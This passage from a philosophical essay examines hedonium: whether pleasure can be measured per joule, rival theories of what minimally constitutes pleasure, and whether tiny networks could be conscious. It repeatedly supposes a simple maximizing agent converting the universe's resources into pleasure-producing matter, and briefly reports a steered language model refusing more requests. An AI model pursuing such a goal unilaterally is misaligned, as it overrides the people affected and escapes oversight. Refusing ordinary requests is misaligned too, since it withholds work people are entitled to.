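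### Pleasure per joule

In the example, the agent can count pleasure and divide it by the energy used to produce it. Shulman made the same assumption in his 2012 post on hedonium. He used H for the number of hedons per joule that the most efficient pleasure-producing matter would yield, and D for the equivalent for pain, in units he called dolors. If circuits were certain to feel pleasure and no better design were possible, H in the example would be 300, because a watt is one joule per second.

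Shulman's default expectation was that H equals D. Magnus Vinding (2022), a philosopher who thinks reducing suffering should come first, examines the reasons for this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. The first is symmetry between pleasure and pain. Human experience seems to count against it, since the pain of a deadly injury may well be worse than any pleasure is good. Shulman answers that evolution could have produced this difference. An animal that dies loses all its future chances to reproduce, while an animal that mates gains only one, so it makes sense for injuries to hurt more than sex pleases. Someone building minds from scratch need not copy this, and Shulman sees no problem with pleasures much more intense than ours. He also thinks the symmetry holds if we go by how agents choose and by the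 number of neurons, or their equivalents, involved (quoted in Knutsson).

The evolutionary point is a good reason not to infer from human experience that D is larger than H, and Vinding largely accepts the biology. One could object that a very successful ancestor might have gained more offspring than a dead one lost, but Vinding replies that such success takes continual effort, while a single death ends everything. But the biology doesn't show that H and D are equal. If we know nothing about two mountains, we have no reason to think either is higher, but we would be surprised if they were exactly the same height. Vinding's main complaint is similarly that Shulman assumes symmetry without arguing for it.

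Some theories of pleasure also make symmetry unlikely. Perhaps people act mainly to satisfy needs and cravings, and pleasure is relief from them. Vinding cites some Epicureans who held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If they were right, pain could keep getting worse while nothing could be better than an undisturbed mind, so it would make little sense to look for pleasures as intense as the worst pain. Other theories have trouble even explaining why pain is the opposite of pleasure. Klocksiem (2010) notes in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness* that this is hardest for theories that treat the two as sensations or features of sensations, because it is hard to see how one sensation could be the opposite of another.

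The argument for hedonium doesn't depend on H equaling D, since it compares only different ways to produce pleasure. The comparison with pain matters when a project might produce pain by mistake. If D were ten times H, a project that mistakenly turned one eleventh of its material into dolorium would produce as much pain as pleasure. If the two were equal, the same mistake would reduce the project's net pleasure by only about a fifth.

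### What is a unit of pleasure?

Knutsson objects that nobody can assess the claim until someone says what hedons and dolors are, but he doesn't argue that H and D differ. He adds that H and D are rates and don't measure intensity. The matter that produces the most pleasure per joule might feel only faint pleasure, and H could equal D even if the worst pains were far more intense than the best pleasures. The two rates also leave out what it takes to design and build the hardware, and Knutsson notes that hardware for pain might be easier to make.

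Which design counts as best can depend on the unit of pleasure. One proposal defines a hedon as a just noticeable difference in pleasantness. Suppose a woman can distinguish 50 steps between feeling neutral and feeling ecstatic, while a device can distinguish 1,000 steps between neutral and mildly content. By this measure, the device at its best has twenty times as much pleasure as the woman at hers. An engineer maximizing hedons would then try to make minds more discerning rather than happier. With artificial hardware, someone would also have to decide what counts as noticing a difference, and Knutsson observes that the answer to the efficiency question would depend on that decision.

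Someone still has to decide how pleasure depends on the number of neurons, even if neurons look like a more objective basis. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough model of a future in which humanity spreads through space and takes animals along. When they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, the total was positive because happy people dominated it. Using the square root instead made the total negative, because it gave much more weight to small wild animals, whose lives they assumed were bad on average. They warn that changing other uncertain assumptions could reverse the sign again.

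The same choice matters for hedonium. Suppose a bare circuit has a millionth as many neurons, or equivalent components, as a person. If we weight by the number of components, the 100,000 circuits in the example are worth 0.18, far less than the 150 for people. If we weight by the square root of that number, each circuit gets a thousandth of a person's weight, and the circuits are worth 180. That is slightly more than the total for people, but much less than the 1,500 for emulated minds.

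Another option is to define the units by the exchanges we would accept. One dolor could be the most pain we would accept adding to the world in return for one hedon. This gives the words a clear meaning, but it makes H and D depend on values as well as engineering. A person who thinks pain matters more would count more dolors in the same headache, and so would get a higher D for the same hardware.

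Shulman would compare utilitarians by asking how much hedonium they would want in return for a given amount of dolorium. A traditional utilitarian who believed that H equals D would accept slightly more than one joule's worth of hedonium for each joule's worth of dolorium, while someone more concerned about suffering might demand ten. Knutsson objects that we couldn't tell from their answers why they disagreed. The second person might care more about pain, or might have the same values and believe that dolorium is ten times as efficient as hedonium.

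### Can anyone add pleasures up?

Even a well-defined unit would be of little use if pleasures couldn't be added. In a longer essay on measuring happiness and suffering, Knutsson explains that totaling them across individuals requires a single additive ratio scale for everyone. Length has such a scale, because one plank can be twice as long as another and laying planks end to end adds their lengths. If happiness and suffering were like this, we could say that Ann's suffering is twice as great as the happiness Ben, Chloe and Diana each feel, and that the group's total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Doubling all the numbers would change nothing important, because the ratios would be the same and the total would still be positive.

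Weaker scales don't permit this. Race results rank the runners, but we can't add second place to third place. Celsius temperatures measure differences, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. An agent that creates new beings needs a non-arbitrary zero, since it has to know whether a faintly pleased circuit is better than no circuit.

Many researchers doubt that we can measure happiness on a ratio scale. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom Knutsson cites, reports that economics textbooks usually reject measurable utility, and that similar skepticism is very common among psychologists and sociologists who study happiness. That doesn't show the skepticism is correct, and Knutsson notes that philosophers seem somewhat more optimistic. Part of the doubt concerns comparisons between people. If the strength of a preference consists in what someone would choose, then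 one person's preferences have strengths relative to each other but not to another person's, because no single person chooses with both sets of preferences.

Another reason for doubt is that pleasures differ so much from one another. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* (Moen 2012) contrasts the taste of ice cream, the feeling of being loved and the excitement of a detective story. If these share no common quality, it is hard to see what we could have more or less of. Yet we rank pleasures without much trouble. In one of the paper's examples, someone enjoys the first four slices of bread, feels neutral about the next two and finds it painful to eat any more.

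Moen prefers the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. Two experiences could then differ in every other way and still be equally pleasant, much as a flute and a drum can be equally loud. Another explanation is that what pleasures have in common is our response to them, such as wanting them to continue. Moen thinks this is backwards, since we want pancakes because they taste good.

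If he is right, a scale would have something to measure, and its zero may be at the slices the eater finds neutral. But the ranking alone doesn't show that the scale has units, because the eater can tell us that the second slice was better than the fourth without being able to say whether it was twice as good.

Knutsson doubts that pleasures and pains come in quantities that anyone could sum. He thinks the claim that a future contains more happiness than suffering is at least partly a value judgment. He cites Derek Parfit, who held that a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both over neither. For example, a climber who says that the pleasure of a summit view was greater than the pain of the intense cold is, in this sense, saying that the climb was worth it.

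### What survives if comparisons are rough

Part of the argument for hedonium requires only counting pleasures, without measuring them. Suppose we knew that each circuit in the example was exactly as pleased as each person. We could pair the 50 people with 50 circuits, and 99,950 pleased circuits would be left over. Anyone who thinks that further pleasures make things better, no matter whose they are, should prefer the circuits.

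Pairing doesn't work if the circuits might feel nothing. The agent then has to compare the certain pleasure of 50 people with a 0.6 probability of 100,000 equal pleasures. It needs numbers for this, but it can choose them itself. A utility function can express which gambles an agent would accept, whether or not nature contains hedons, so an agent can keep maximizing even if Knutsson is right. The numbers would then reflect the agent's values, and two agents that both cared only about pleasure might disagree about which matter was hedonium without either being wrong about the facts.

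The hardest case is when each circuit is only faintly pleased. In the example, the power for one person could run 2,000 circuits, so the agent has to decide whether 2,000 faint pleasures are worth more than one strong one. Althaus uses questions of this general form in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, which proposes surveying how people weigh happiness against suffering. For instance, he asks how many people a utopia would need before we would create it along with 100 others who suffer extremely. He compares concrete cases because he doubts that happiness has objective units.

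The answers might not reduce to a single exchange rate. Althaus imagines a woman named Anna who would accept a week of depression for an hour of flourishing, but would accept a minute of torture only for many years of flourishing. Someone could also trade mild pleasures for one another at a steady rate but refuse to give up a great joy for any number of them.

That refusal is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. A series of pleasures could run from the person's joy down to the circuit's faint contentment, each only slightly weaker than the one before. If some number of pleasures at each step makes up for one at the step above, then some number of the faintest makes up for the joy. Anyone who denies that conclusion has to say that somewhere in the series, no number of pleasures can make up for one that is only slightly stronger. Yet even if enough circuits could make up for the person,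 2,000 might not be enough. If it always took three pleasures to make up for one at the step above, a series of six steps would require 729 circuits, but a series of seven would require 2,187.

Rough comparisons are therefore enough when the circuits have a large advantage. They won't settle a choice between two efficient designs if one produces moments of calm contentment and the other produces slightly fewer moments of delight for the same power. If neither is better and they aren't exactly equal, the agent has two candidates for hedonium and no reason to fill the universe with only one of them.

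## What is the least structure that could amount to pleasure?

The last example simply assumed that the bare circuit ran on 0.01 watts. To build hedonium, an agent would need a theory of what pleasure is, and would have to work out from it the minimal correlate, the smallest structure that would be sufficient for pleasure if the theory were true. There are several such theories, and applying them to a child eating ice cream would nearly always give the same answer, but engineers who used them to design hedonium would build very different machines.

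### What a rat's face shows

Much of what neuroscientists know about the causes of pleasure comes from giving rats sweet things to taste. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015) describe the method in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*. It began with observations of human infants. An experimenter runs a solution into the rat's mouth through a tube and watches its face and paws. Sugar makes the rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, while bitter quinine makes it gape and rub its chin. Researchers call the first kind of reaction "liking", in quotation marks because a conscious feeling may or may not come with it.

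These reactions depend on the body's needs and past experience as well as the chemistry of the taste. A rat normally gapes at very salty water, but a rat short of salt shows "liking" for the same solution. A rat that once felt sick after a sweet drink gapes at sweetness.

"Liking" can also be separated from "wanting", the motivation to pursue a reward. When experimenters electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger, rats ate more than four times as much food but showed no more "liking" for sugar. Rats whose dopamine system has been destroyed may stop eating altogether, yet they show as much "liking" as before when sugar is placed in their mouths. An engineer who judged pleasure by how hard an animal works for something could therefore fill the universe with "wanting" instead of pleasure.

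A few small patches of brain, known as hedonic hotspots, can increase "liking". One, in the rear half of the ventral pallidum, deep in the forebrain, has a volume of about 0.8 cubic millimeters, very roughly a 2,500th of a rat's brain. A drug that activates opioid receptors there makes rats show much more "liking" for sugar, while the same drug in the front half reduces it. Another hotspot is in the nucleus accumbens, where opioid drugs increased "liking" by at least 250 percent at the most responsive sites.

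The pallidum hotspot is the only known place where damage turns "liking" for sugar into disgust. Damage to the accumbens may reduce pleasure only slightly, according to *Can they Feel?*, a paper about patients who are aware but can't move to show it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes the whole circuit as small and fragile, and suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

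All this sounds encouraging for a builder of hedonium, especially if every pleasure uses the same circuit, because an engineer might then hope to run that circuit alone. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* calls this the bolt-on view, on which music and drinking become pleasant when activity in a common circuit is added to them. On the dissimilarity view, different pleasures have different physiology. The evidence so far favors considerable overlap in the physiology of different pleasures.

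The experiments don't show that this would work. The drug increased the response to sugar in a rat that was tasting sugar and still had the rest of its brain. The hotspots may only amplify the response to a sensation, in which case they would produce no pleasure without one. Stimulating one hotspot also raises "liking" only if the other takes part. On this account, the minimal correlate probably includes the linked hotspots and some sensation for them to act on, but it could leave out craving, language, planning and most of memory.

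The least structure might be smaller still. Rats go on reacting to sweet and bitter tastes after experimenters cut the forebrain off from the brainstem, and infants born without most of the forebrain show similar rudimentary reactions. Perhaps a brainstem is enough for a little pleasure, or perhaps facial "liking" reactions can occur without pleasure, in which case the method that located the hotspots doesn't always measure pleasure. Castro and colleagues note that these rats' reactions no longer change with hunger, and that the rats can't learn to find a taste disgusting. The brainstem alone seems to do much less evaluating than a whole brain does.

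### Better than expected

Other researchers approach pleasure through learning. A reward prediction error is the reward an agent gets minus the reward it expected, so a man who expects a five-dollar tip and gets eight has an error of plus three. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reviews an experiment in which people gambled for small sums and repeatedly reported how happy they were. Their happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on how much they had won overall. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result.

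Eldar and colleagues propose that mood represents momentum, or whether things in general are getting better or worse. An animal that finds more fruit than it expected on several trees in a row is probably in a good season, and it would learn too slowly if it revised its expectations one tree at a time. A good mood makes each further fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster.

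The model that Eldar and Yael Niv built on this idea, which *Navigating Uncertainty* sets out, needs only two changing numbers, an expectation Q and a mood μ. When a reward r arrives, the agent does three things:

- It perceives the reward as r′ = r·γ^μ, so if γ is above 1, a good mood inflates it.
- It moves its expectation toward what it perceived: Q becomes Q + α(r′ − Q).
- It moves its mood toward the latest surprise: μ becomes tanh(μ + η(r − Q − μ)), using the old Q. The function tanh keeps the mood between −1 and 1.

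Suppose the expectation and the mood both start at zero, with α = 0.2, η = 0.5 and γ = 1.5, and the agent receives one coin after another. The first coin seems worth 1. It raises the expectation to 0.2 and the mood to 0.46, so the second coin seems worth about 1.21.

If pleasure were a positive prediction error, its minimal correlate would need only a reward signal, a stored expectation and a subtraction. It wouldn't even need the mood. However, ordinary learning would soon make the pleasure disappear by bringing the expectation closer to the reward. The best hedonium would therefore be a machine that learns badly, adjusting its expectation less after good surprises than after bad ones. Suppose it receives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and moves its expectation a tenth of the way towards the reward after a good surprise but three tenths of the way after a bad one. Its expectation hovers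 around 0.25 although the average reward is 0.5, so on average it gets 0.25 more than it expects, indefinitely. If it learned nothing from good surprises, its expectation would sink to zero and the average error would rise to 0.5. Eldar and colleagues suggest that the reverse may be one cause of depression, because people who learn too little from bad outcomes keep expecting too much and are repeatedly disappointed.

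They don't claim that pleasure consists of prediction errors, only that errors affect mood and that mood helps with learning. The correlation is strong but leaves room for other causes. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, a model that combined recent errors with sure payments, the expected values of gambles and a gradual drift explained on average between 47 and 69 percent of the variation in happiness ratings, depending on the group. Dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, yet rats without a working dopamine system still "like" sugar, which is a reason to doubt that pleasure consists of those errors. But boosting dopamine in people can make some rewards bring more happiness, so perhaps reported happiness includes more than the pleasantness of a taste.

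### Relief from confusion

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, instead define valence as the rate at which free energy falls, −dF/dt. Free energy (F) measures how badly an agent's model of the world fits what it senses. It is an upper bound on surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the sensation. By this definition, an agent feels good when its model's fit is improving and bad when it is getting worse.

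Joffily and Coricelli then distinguish several emotions by how that rate itself changes. The agent is hopeful when free energy falls faster and faster, and happy when it is still falling but more slowly. Fear and unhappiness correspond in the same way to rising free energy. They give jokes and magic tricks as examples, since we enjoy them most at the moment we understand them.

Joffily and Coricelli also simulated a learner that watched 320 plays of a slot machine. The machine paid out half the time at first, then switched between paying out 90 and 10 percent of the time, then went back to half. When valence turned negative, the learner treated this as a sign that the machine had changed and gave recent results more weight. It adapted much like a more complex learner that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was, but it needed two hidden states and two parameters instead of three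 of each. They add that an agent can have valence without representing it. On a literal reading, a program that learns to forecast rain has positive valence whenever its forecasts are improving.

The definition has an awkward consequence for hedonium, though Joffily and Coricelli don't discuss it. If we add up valence over a period, everything in the middle cancels:

∫₀ᵀ (−dF/dt) dt = F(0) − F(T)

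A machine whose free energy goes from 5 to 1 has had 4 units of net pleasure, whatever happened on the way. If it later returns to 5, its total is zero. When a machine has finitely many possible sensations, its free energy can't go below zero, so a machine that starts at 5 can never accumulate more than 5 units. To keep producing pleasure, an engineer would have to build confused machines, let them work things out, and replace them with new ones.

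In later work, the minimal correlate of pleasure is somewhat larger. *How mood tunes prediction* describes mood as reflecting how an agent expects its free energy to change, so the agent must estimate its own progress as well as model the world.

Reward prediction error and falling free energy can give different results. A machine that always receives 1 but is stuck expecting 0 has the same large positive prediction error every round. Its free energy is high but constant, so its valence is zero by Joffily and Coricelli's definition. Experiments with people also give mixed results. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that people tend to feel better in perception tasks when they predict correctly, whereas in gambling tasks they tend to feel better after a positive error, which also means they have just won more money than expected.

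### Wanting to feel this

Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is a pleasure if its subject wants to be feeling it. On this view, a massage and the smell of fresh bread can both be pleasures even though they feel nothing alike. In the final version of the definition, a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if its subject has, at that time, an intrinsic desire for that very sensation to be occurring then.

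Heathwood has a reason for each condition. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting, but only as a sign that the alcohol is working, so the desire isn't intrinsic. A man may long for a sugary cereal he loved as a child and then find it sickly. He wanted a taste of that kind, but he doesn't want the actual taste now in his mouth.

On this view, pleasure and pain are opposites because wanting a sensation is the opposite of wanting not to have it. The view also gives them a common scale, the strength of the desire. One objection is that a researcher who studies his own dizziness could come to want it for its own sake even though it is still unpleasant. Heathwood replies that if the researcher really wants the feeling for itself, he likes it, and it has become pleasant for him. We find that hard to believe because we wouldn't enjoy it, just as people who hate spicy food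 may find it hard to see the appeal of vindaloo.

Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, report that the most common complaint about desire theories of pain is that they get the order of explanation wrong. Moen makes the same point when he says that we want pancakes because they taste good. This is a serious difficulty, although someone who shares Heathwood's view can answer that "because it's pleasant" only expresses the desire and doesn't give a further reason for it.

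The rats that ate four times as much without more "liking" aren't clearly a counterexample to Heathwood's definition. They wanted food, but the definition requires a desire for the sensation they were already having, and the experiment didn't measure that desire.

The minimal correlate is a subject with one sensation and a desire for it. Any sensation will do, so an engineer would choose whichever took the fewest resources, perhaps a faint hum, and make the subject want it very much. How small the subject could be depends on what a desire is. Heathwood treats desire as a basic notion, a "mental thumbs up", and doesn't analyze it. If having desires requires beliefs and some ability to act, hedonium would need a fairly complete mind. If a fixed tag on a signal were enough, hedonium could be very simple, but it is hard to see what would make the tag a desire for the hum rather than just a mark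 next to it.

### A feeling of its own, or a dimension of other feelings

The older alternative is that pleasure is a particular feeling that massages and fresh bread both cause. Heathwood rejects this because we don't find a common feeling when we look for it, though Bain and Brady note that some philosophers report finding one when they introspect. Moen avoids the problem by treating pleasantness as a dimension of experience, like loudness.

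The two versions lead to different designs for hedonium. If pleasure is a feeling of its own, hedonium could consist of only that feeling. If pleasure is a dimension of experience, hedonium must also have other experiential qualities, just as a loud sound must have qualities besides loudness. Those other qualities could be very dull. Neither version specifies which arrangements of matter have the feeling, so neither determines the physical size of the minimal correlate.

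A rare condition called pain asymbolia offers some evidence that valence can be separated from the rest of an experience. Bain and Brady describe patients who feel pinches and pinpricks and call them painful, but don't mind them and sometimes smile. The sensation seems able to survive without its unpleasantness. The purest hedonium would need valence without the sensation, and these patients are not evidence that this is possible.

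### Symmetry

Michael Edward Johnson's *Principia Qualia* (2016) contains the most ambitious proposal. Johnson assumes that every experience corresponds to a mathematical object with the same structure, and conjectures that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. One of his motivating examples is musical harmony. The theory would apply to any conscious system, whether or not it had neurons, rewards or desires.

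Most of us prefer a song to a steady hum, even though the hum is more regular. Johnson can reply that his theory is about the symmetry of the listener's experience, not of the sound. But this makes the theory hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to derive the mathematical object from a brain. Without one, an engineer can't tell whether a crystal, which is physically very symmetrical, would be blissful or feel nothing. Neuroscientists who discussed the theory on the EA Forum in 2021 complained mainly about vague definitions and thin evidence. Johnson's colleagues have suggested estimating the harmony of brain activity from scans and comparing it with how people say they feel. A good match would be impressive, but it would show only that this kind of harmony accompanies pleasure in human brains.

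### Checklists for machines

Someone who can't choose between theories might look for features that many of them share. In *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, Campero (2024) collects 13 conditions from the literature and warns that some are supposed to be necessary, some sufficient and some merely important. A few are very simple. One is that pain occurs when danger signals cross a threshold of intensity. Another comes from the Conscious Turing Machine, a formal model from Blum and Blum's (2021) *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*. In this model, many processors compete to put a message into a single shared memory, which broadcasts the winner to all of them. Each processor gives its message a weight, whose sign marks the content as good or bad. In Campero's summary, pleasure and pain are messages so intense that they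 take over the shared memory.

Campero also finds four roles that valence plays in much of this work. It motivates us, allows trade-offs between different experiences, gives us a reason to change the experience itself (as when we take a painkiller), and feels like our own.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes a much less demanding view, "simple valence", on which consistent preferences and expressions of like or dislike are evidence of basic experience. Under this view, a system designed to appear to have feelings could be mistaken for one that has them.

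Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, finds that language models already meet the thin requirements for a state that works like valence: it has a positive and a negative side, varies in strength, comes and goes, and responds predictably to events. In one experiment, Han and colleagues rewarded a small model for finding its way through a maze, and found a pattern of internal activity that tracked success or failure, even on unrelated mathematics problems. When they strengthened the "failure" end of this pattern, the model expressed self-doubt and refused more requests. Williams isn't persuaded that this is valence, because a cool-headed chess player also keeps track of how well the game is going and may feel neither pleasure nor displeasure about it.

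The more demanding requirements resemble Campero's, and most are still untested in language models. The evidence on ownership is unfavorable so far. Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns for emotions such as fear in a larger model, but the model used the same patterns to represent emotions on its own side of the conversation and on the user's. The evidence on trade-offs is more favorable. When Gilg and colleagues strengthened a model's internal signal of preference, they could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have avoided, though removing the signal hardly changed its choices.

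The prediction-error machine easily meets the thin requirements but has none of the rest. An engineer could add token versions of the rest: a switch that prolongs whatever raises the number, a second input to trade off against the first, and a label that reads "mine". But the listed signs are meant for recognizing pleasure in systems that nobody built to match them, so they are a poor guide to building a system that has pleasure.

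### Comparing the designs

| What pleasure is | Minimal correlate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in "liking" circuits | Linked hotspots and a sensation for them to act on, or possibly a brainstem | Craving, planning, language |
| Reward prediction error | A reward signal, a stored expectation and a subtraction | Sensation, desire, a subject |
| Falling free energy | A predictive model that is improving | Reward, desire, lasting contentment |
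| A sensation its subject wants for its own sake | A subject, any sensation and a desire for it | Reward circuitry, any special feeling |
| A feeling of its own | That feeling alone; physical size unknown | Every other experience |
| A dimension of experience | One dull experience that is pleasant; physical size unknown | Most of the variety in experience |
| Symmetry of experience | A conscious system whose experience is highly symmetrical; physical size unknown | Learning, reward, desire |
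| A set of functional roles | A system that acts, makes trade-offs and treats the state as its own | Anything that plays no part in those roles |

A woman getting into an unexpectedly good bath has nearly everything in the first two columns. Her hotspots are presumably active, the bath is better than she expected, and she wants to go on feeling the warmth. Half an hour later, the bath is exactly as she expects, and she still wants to be feeling it. She is still enjoying herself by Heathwood's definition, but she feels no pleasure according to pure prediction-error and free-energy theories. If pleasure is prediction error, the stuck machine that always expects 0 and gets 1 is ideal hedonium, but it has no desire, no hotspots and no improving model. A universe full of such machines might contain more pleasure than anyone has ever felt or none at all, depending on which theory is right.

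Doubt about the theories would restrain a simple maximizing agent no more than doubt about the bare circuit did. If a prediction-error machine ran on a millionth of a watt and would feel as much pleasure as a person if the theory were true, the agent would prefer it to emulated minds as long as the theory had more than one chance in two million of being true. The agent's choice would then depend less on which theory is most plausible than on which theory's minimal correlate of pleasure is smallest.

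### From what happens in a brain to what would be enough

Neuroscience can't yet identify the least structure that could amount to pleasure, because a feature that indicates pleasure in a brain isn't necessarily enough for pleasure wherever it occurs. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* distinguishes brain areas that code for pleasure from those that cause it. Activity in parts of the human orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracks how pleasant people find something, but reproducing that activity might not produce pleasure. The rodent hotspots are better candidates because changing them changes "liking".

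But a cause may produce its effect only in the right surroundings. Striking a match can start a fire in a kitchen but not on the moon, where there is no oxygen. Experiments on hotspots take place in living rats, so they show what increases "liking" given everything else in the rat.

To build pleasure elsewhere, an engineer must know which features of the hotspot to copy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels at which to describe a system: its behavior, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organization as a living body, and its interaction with an environment. The paper is about consciousness in general, but the same choice arises for pleasure. If only the computations matter, software could be enough. If the living body matters, hedonium would need something like a metabolism and would probably use far more power.

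A drug injected into a hotspot changes the chemistry, the signals between neurons and the movements of the tongue all at once, so the experiment can't show which level matters for pleasure. To find out, someone would have to build a system that matches the rat at one level and differs at the others, such as a program that performs the hotspot's computations without any opioids. Even then, it would be unclear how to tell whether the program felt pleasure. We take a real rat's reactions as signs of pleasure because the rat is an animal much like us and its reactions resemble those of human infants, but if a simulated rat licked its paws, we would know only that the programmer had copied the reaction.

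## Could anything so small feel pleasure at all?

A pleasure has to be felt, so anything that has one must be conscious. The theories in the last section are mostly about what makes an experience pleasant, and a machine could fit one of them perfectly without having any experiences. A pocket calculator that subtracts an expected reward from an actual one presumably feels nothing, however large the difference. Anyone who wants to build hedonium therefore has to ask how small a conscious thing can be, as well as how little structure a pleasure needs.

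Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, explains the word "conscious" with examples. The sting of a pinched hand is conscious, and so is a tune you hum silently to yourself. Your knowledge that pomegranates are red was not conscious five minutes ago, although you had it then. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is when it feels the pinch or hears the tune. Being conscious in this sense doesn't mean being awake, clever or self-aware.

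### Nine neurons or fewer

Neuroscientists have proposed many features of brain activity as the basis of consciousness. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) point out that a handful of neurons can have nearly any one of these features. If that feature were enough for consciousness, those neurons would be conscious too, which they think few people would want to accept.

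| Proposed basis of consciousness | Smallest network that has it | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence: signals travel back as well as forward | Two neurons, each connected to the other | 2 |
| A loop of perception and action | A sensor neuron that drives an output neuron, as in a thermostat | 2 |
| Synchrony: neurons fire in time with one another | Three interconnected neurons | 3 |
| Resonance: a winning signal and its inputs sustain each other | Three competing neurons, three inputs and one neuron for vigilance | 7 |
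| Complexity: close-knit groups with many possible states | Three loosely linked groups of three | 9 |

In the seven-neuron network, three neurons receive signals from the same three input neurons and suppress one another until one dominates. That neuron and its inputs then keep each other active. The seventh neuron controls how closely an input must match before the network settles on it.

The nine-neuron network is designed to score high on a measure of complexity that favors groups of neurons that interact strongly with each other, interact weakly with everything else and have many possible states. The links between its three groups can be made as weak as needed. To give each group many states, Herzog and colleagues suppose that p binary digits describe the state of each neuron. The three neurons in a group settle the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50,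 the third in 25 and so on, so the total stays below 200 milliseconds however large p is. With ten digits, a group could agree on one of 1,024 states in 199.8 milliseconds. The tenth vote would take only a fifth of a millisecond, which is faster than real neurons fire, but hedonium needn't be made of real neurons.

Adding more ingredients to a tiny system doesn't make it much more likely to be conscious. Attention might require one extra input from a second small group of cells. Cognition can't be the missing ingredient, since a basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do, presumably without consciousness. Size alone isn't enough either, since ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbors, seem no more likely to be conscious than three.

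Networks this small can reproduce effects researchers use to study consciousness. When one eye is shown a cat and the other a house, most people see the cat for a few seconds, then the house, then the cat again. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) describe a six-neuron model that explains this alternation. They deny that it is a model of consciousness, and it would be odd to think the six neurons see a cat.

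Herzog and colleagues think features such as recurrence and complexity are often necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and that a good theory must explain what else is required. The answer matters a great deal to anyone building hedonium, because meeting that further requirement might take anywhere from seven neurons to seven billion.

### Simple systems that aren't small

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher, gives a more general argument in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. It applies to any theory on which some specific kind of information processing is enough for consciousness:

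1. According to theory T, a system that implements mechanism M has conscious states.
2. Someone could build or design a simple system S that implements M.
3. S is not conscious.
4. Therefore M is not sufficient for consciousness, and T is false.

"Simple" here means easy for a computer scientist to design, so S might have many parts. The clearest example comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (Mallatt, 2021) describes the theory as identifying consciousness with the information that a whole system specifies beyond what its parts specify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a very simple device could score arbitrarily high on this measure. The device consists of many XOR gates, electronic switches that output 1 when exactly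 one of their two inputs is 1. The gates form an expander graph, a network in which each gate has only a few connections but separating any large part from the rest requires cutting many wires. With enough gates, the network would score higher than a human brain.

Tononi accepted the result. A device that does nothing we would call thinking could, in his view, be more conscious than we are.

Shevlin doesn't construct trivial versions of the other theories, and some are too vague for anyone to do so conclusively. He asks whether we should conclude that a theory is false if someone did find a trivial version of it. The theory's defender could accept that S is conscious, deny that S implements M, or agree that S isn't conscious and apply the theory only to people. These three answers lead to very different kinds of hedonium.

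### If very small things can feel

Suppose the seven-neuron network is conscious and someone can make it feel pleasure. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the power for one brain could run about 12 billion such networks. Together they would feel more pleasure than a person if each felt more than one twelve-billionth as much.

Some theorists who accept that very small systems can be conscious say that they are only barely so. But even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the network feels anything, and it would then feel a thousandth as much as a person, its expected pleasure per watt is still about 12 times a person's. This advantage disappears only if pleasure shrinks at least as fast as the number of neurons, so on most assumptions, if such small systems can be conscious, hedonium would need little energy to produce pleasure.

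If such small networks can feel pleasure, pleasures are also hard to count. Herzog and colleagues ask what happens when someone connects two conscious networks of three neurons each. There might be one subject, still two, or several new ones made of different combinations of neurons. Suppose that any two mutually connected neurons form a subject. A hundred neurons wired in separate pairs then contain 50 subjects, but they contain 4,950 if each neuron is connected to every other. If every larger group counts as well, there are about 10³⁰ subjects. An agent that counted this way would use its resources to add wiring, but it is hard to believe that adding connections among a hundred cells could create so much pleasure.

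According to integrated information theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest score for integrated information is conscious, and its parts are not. Mallatt notes that this also rules out group minds, since people in a crowd interact too weakly for the crowd to score higher than its members. A builder who accepted the theory would have to keep units of hedonium fairly separate, because units that interacted too strongly might merge into a single subject.

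Theories without such a rule face what Doerig and colleagues call the large network argument. If fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems. We have no idea what these subsystems would feel, and a person's happiness might tell us nothing about theirs.

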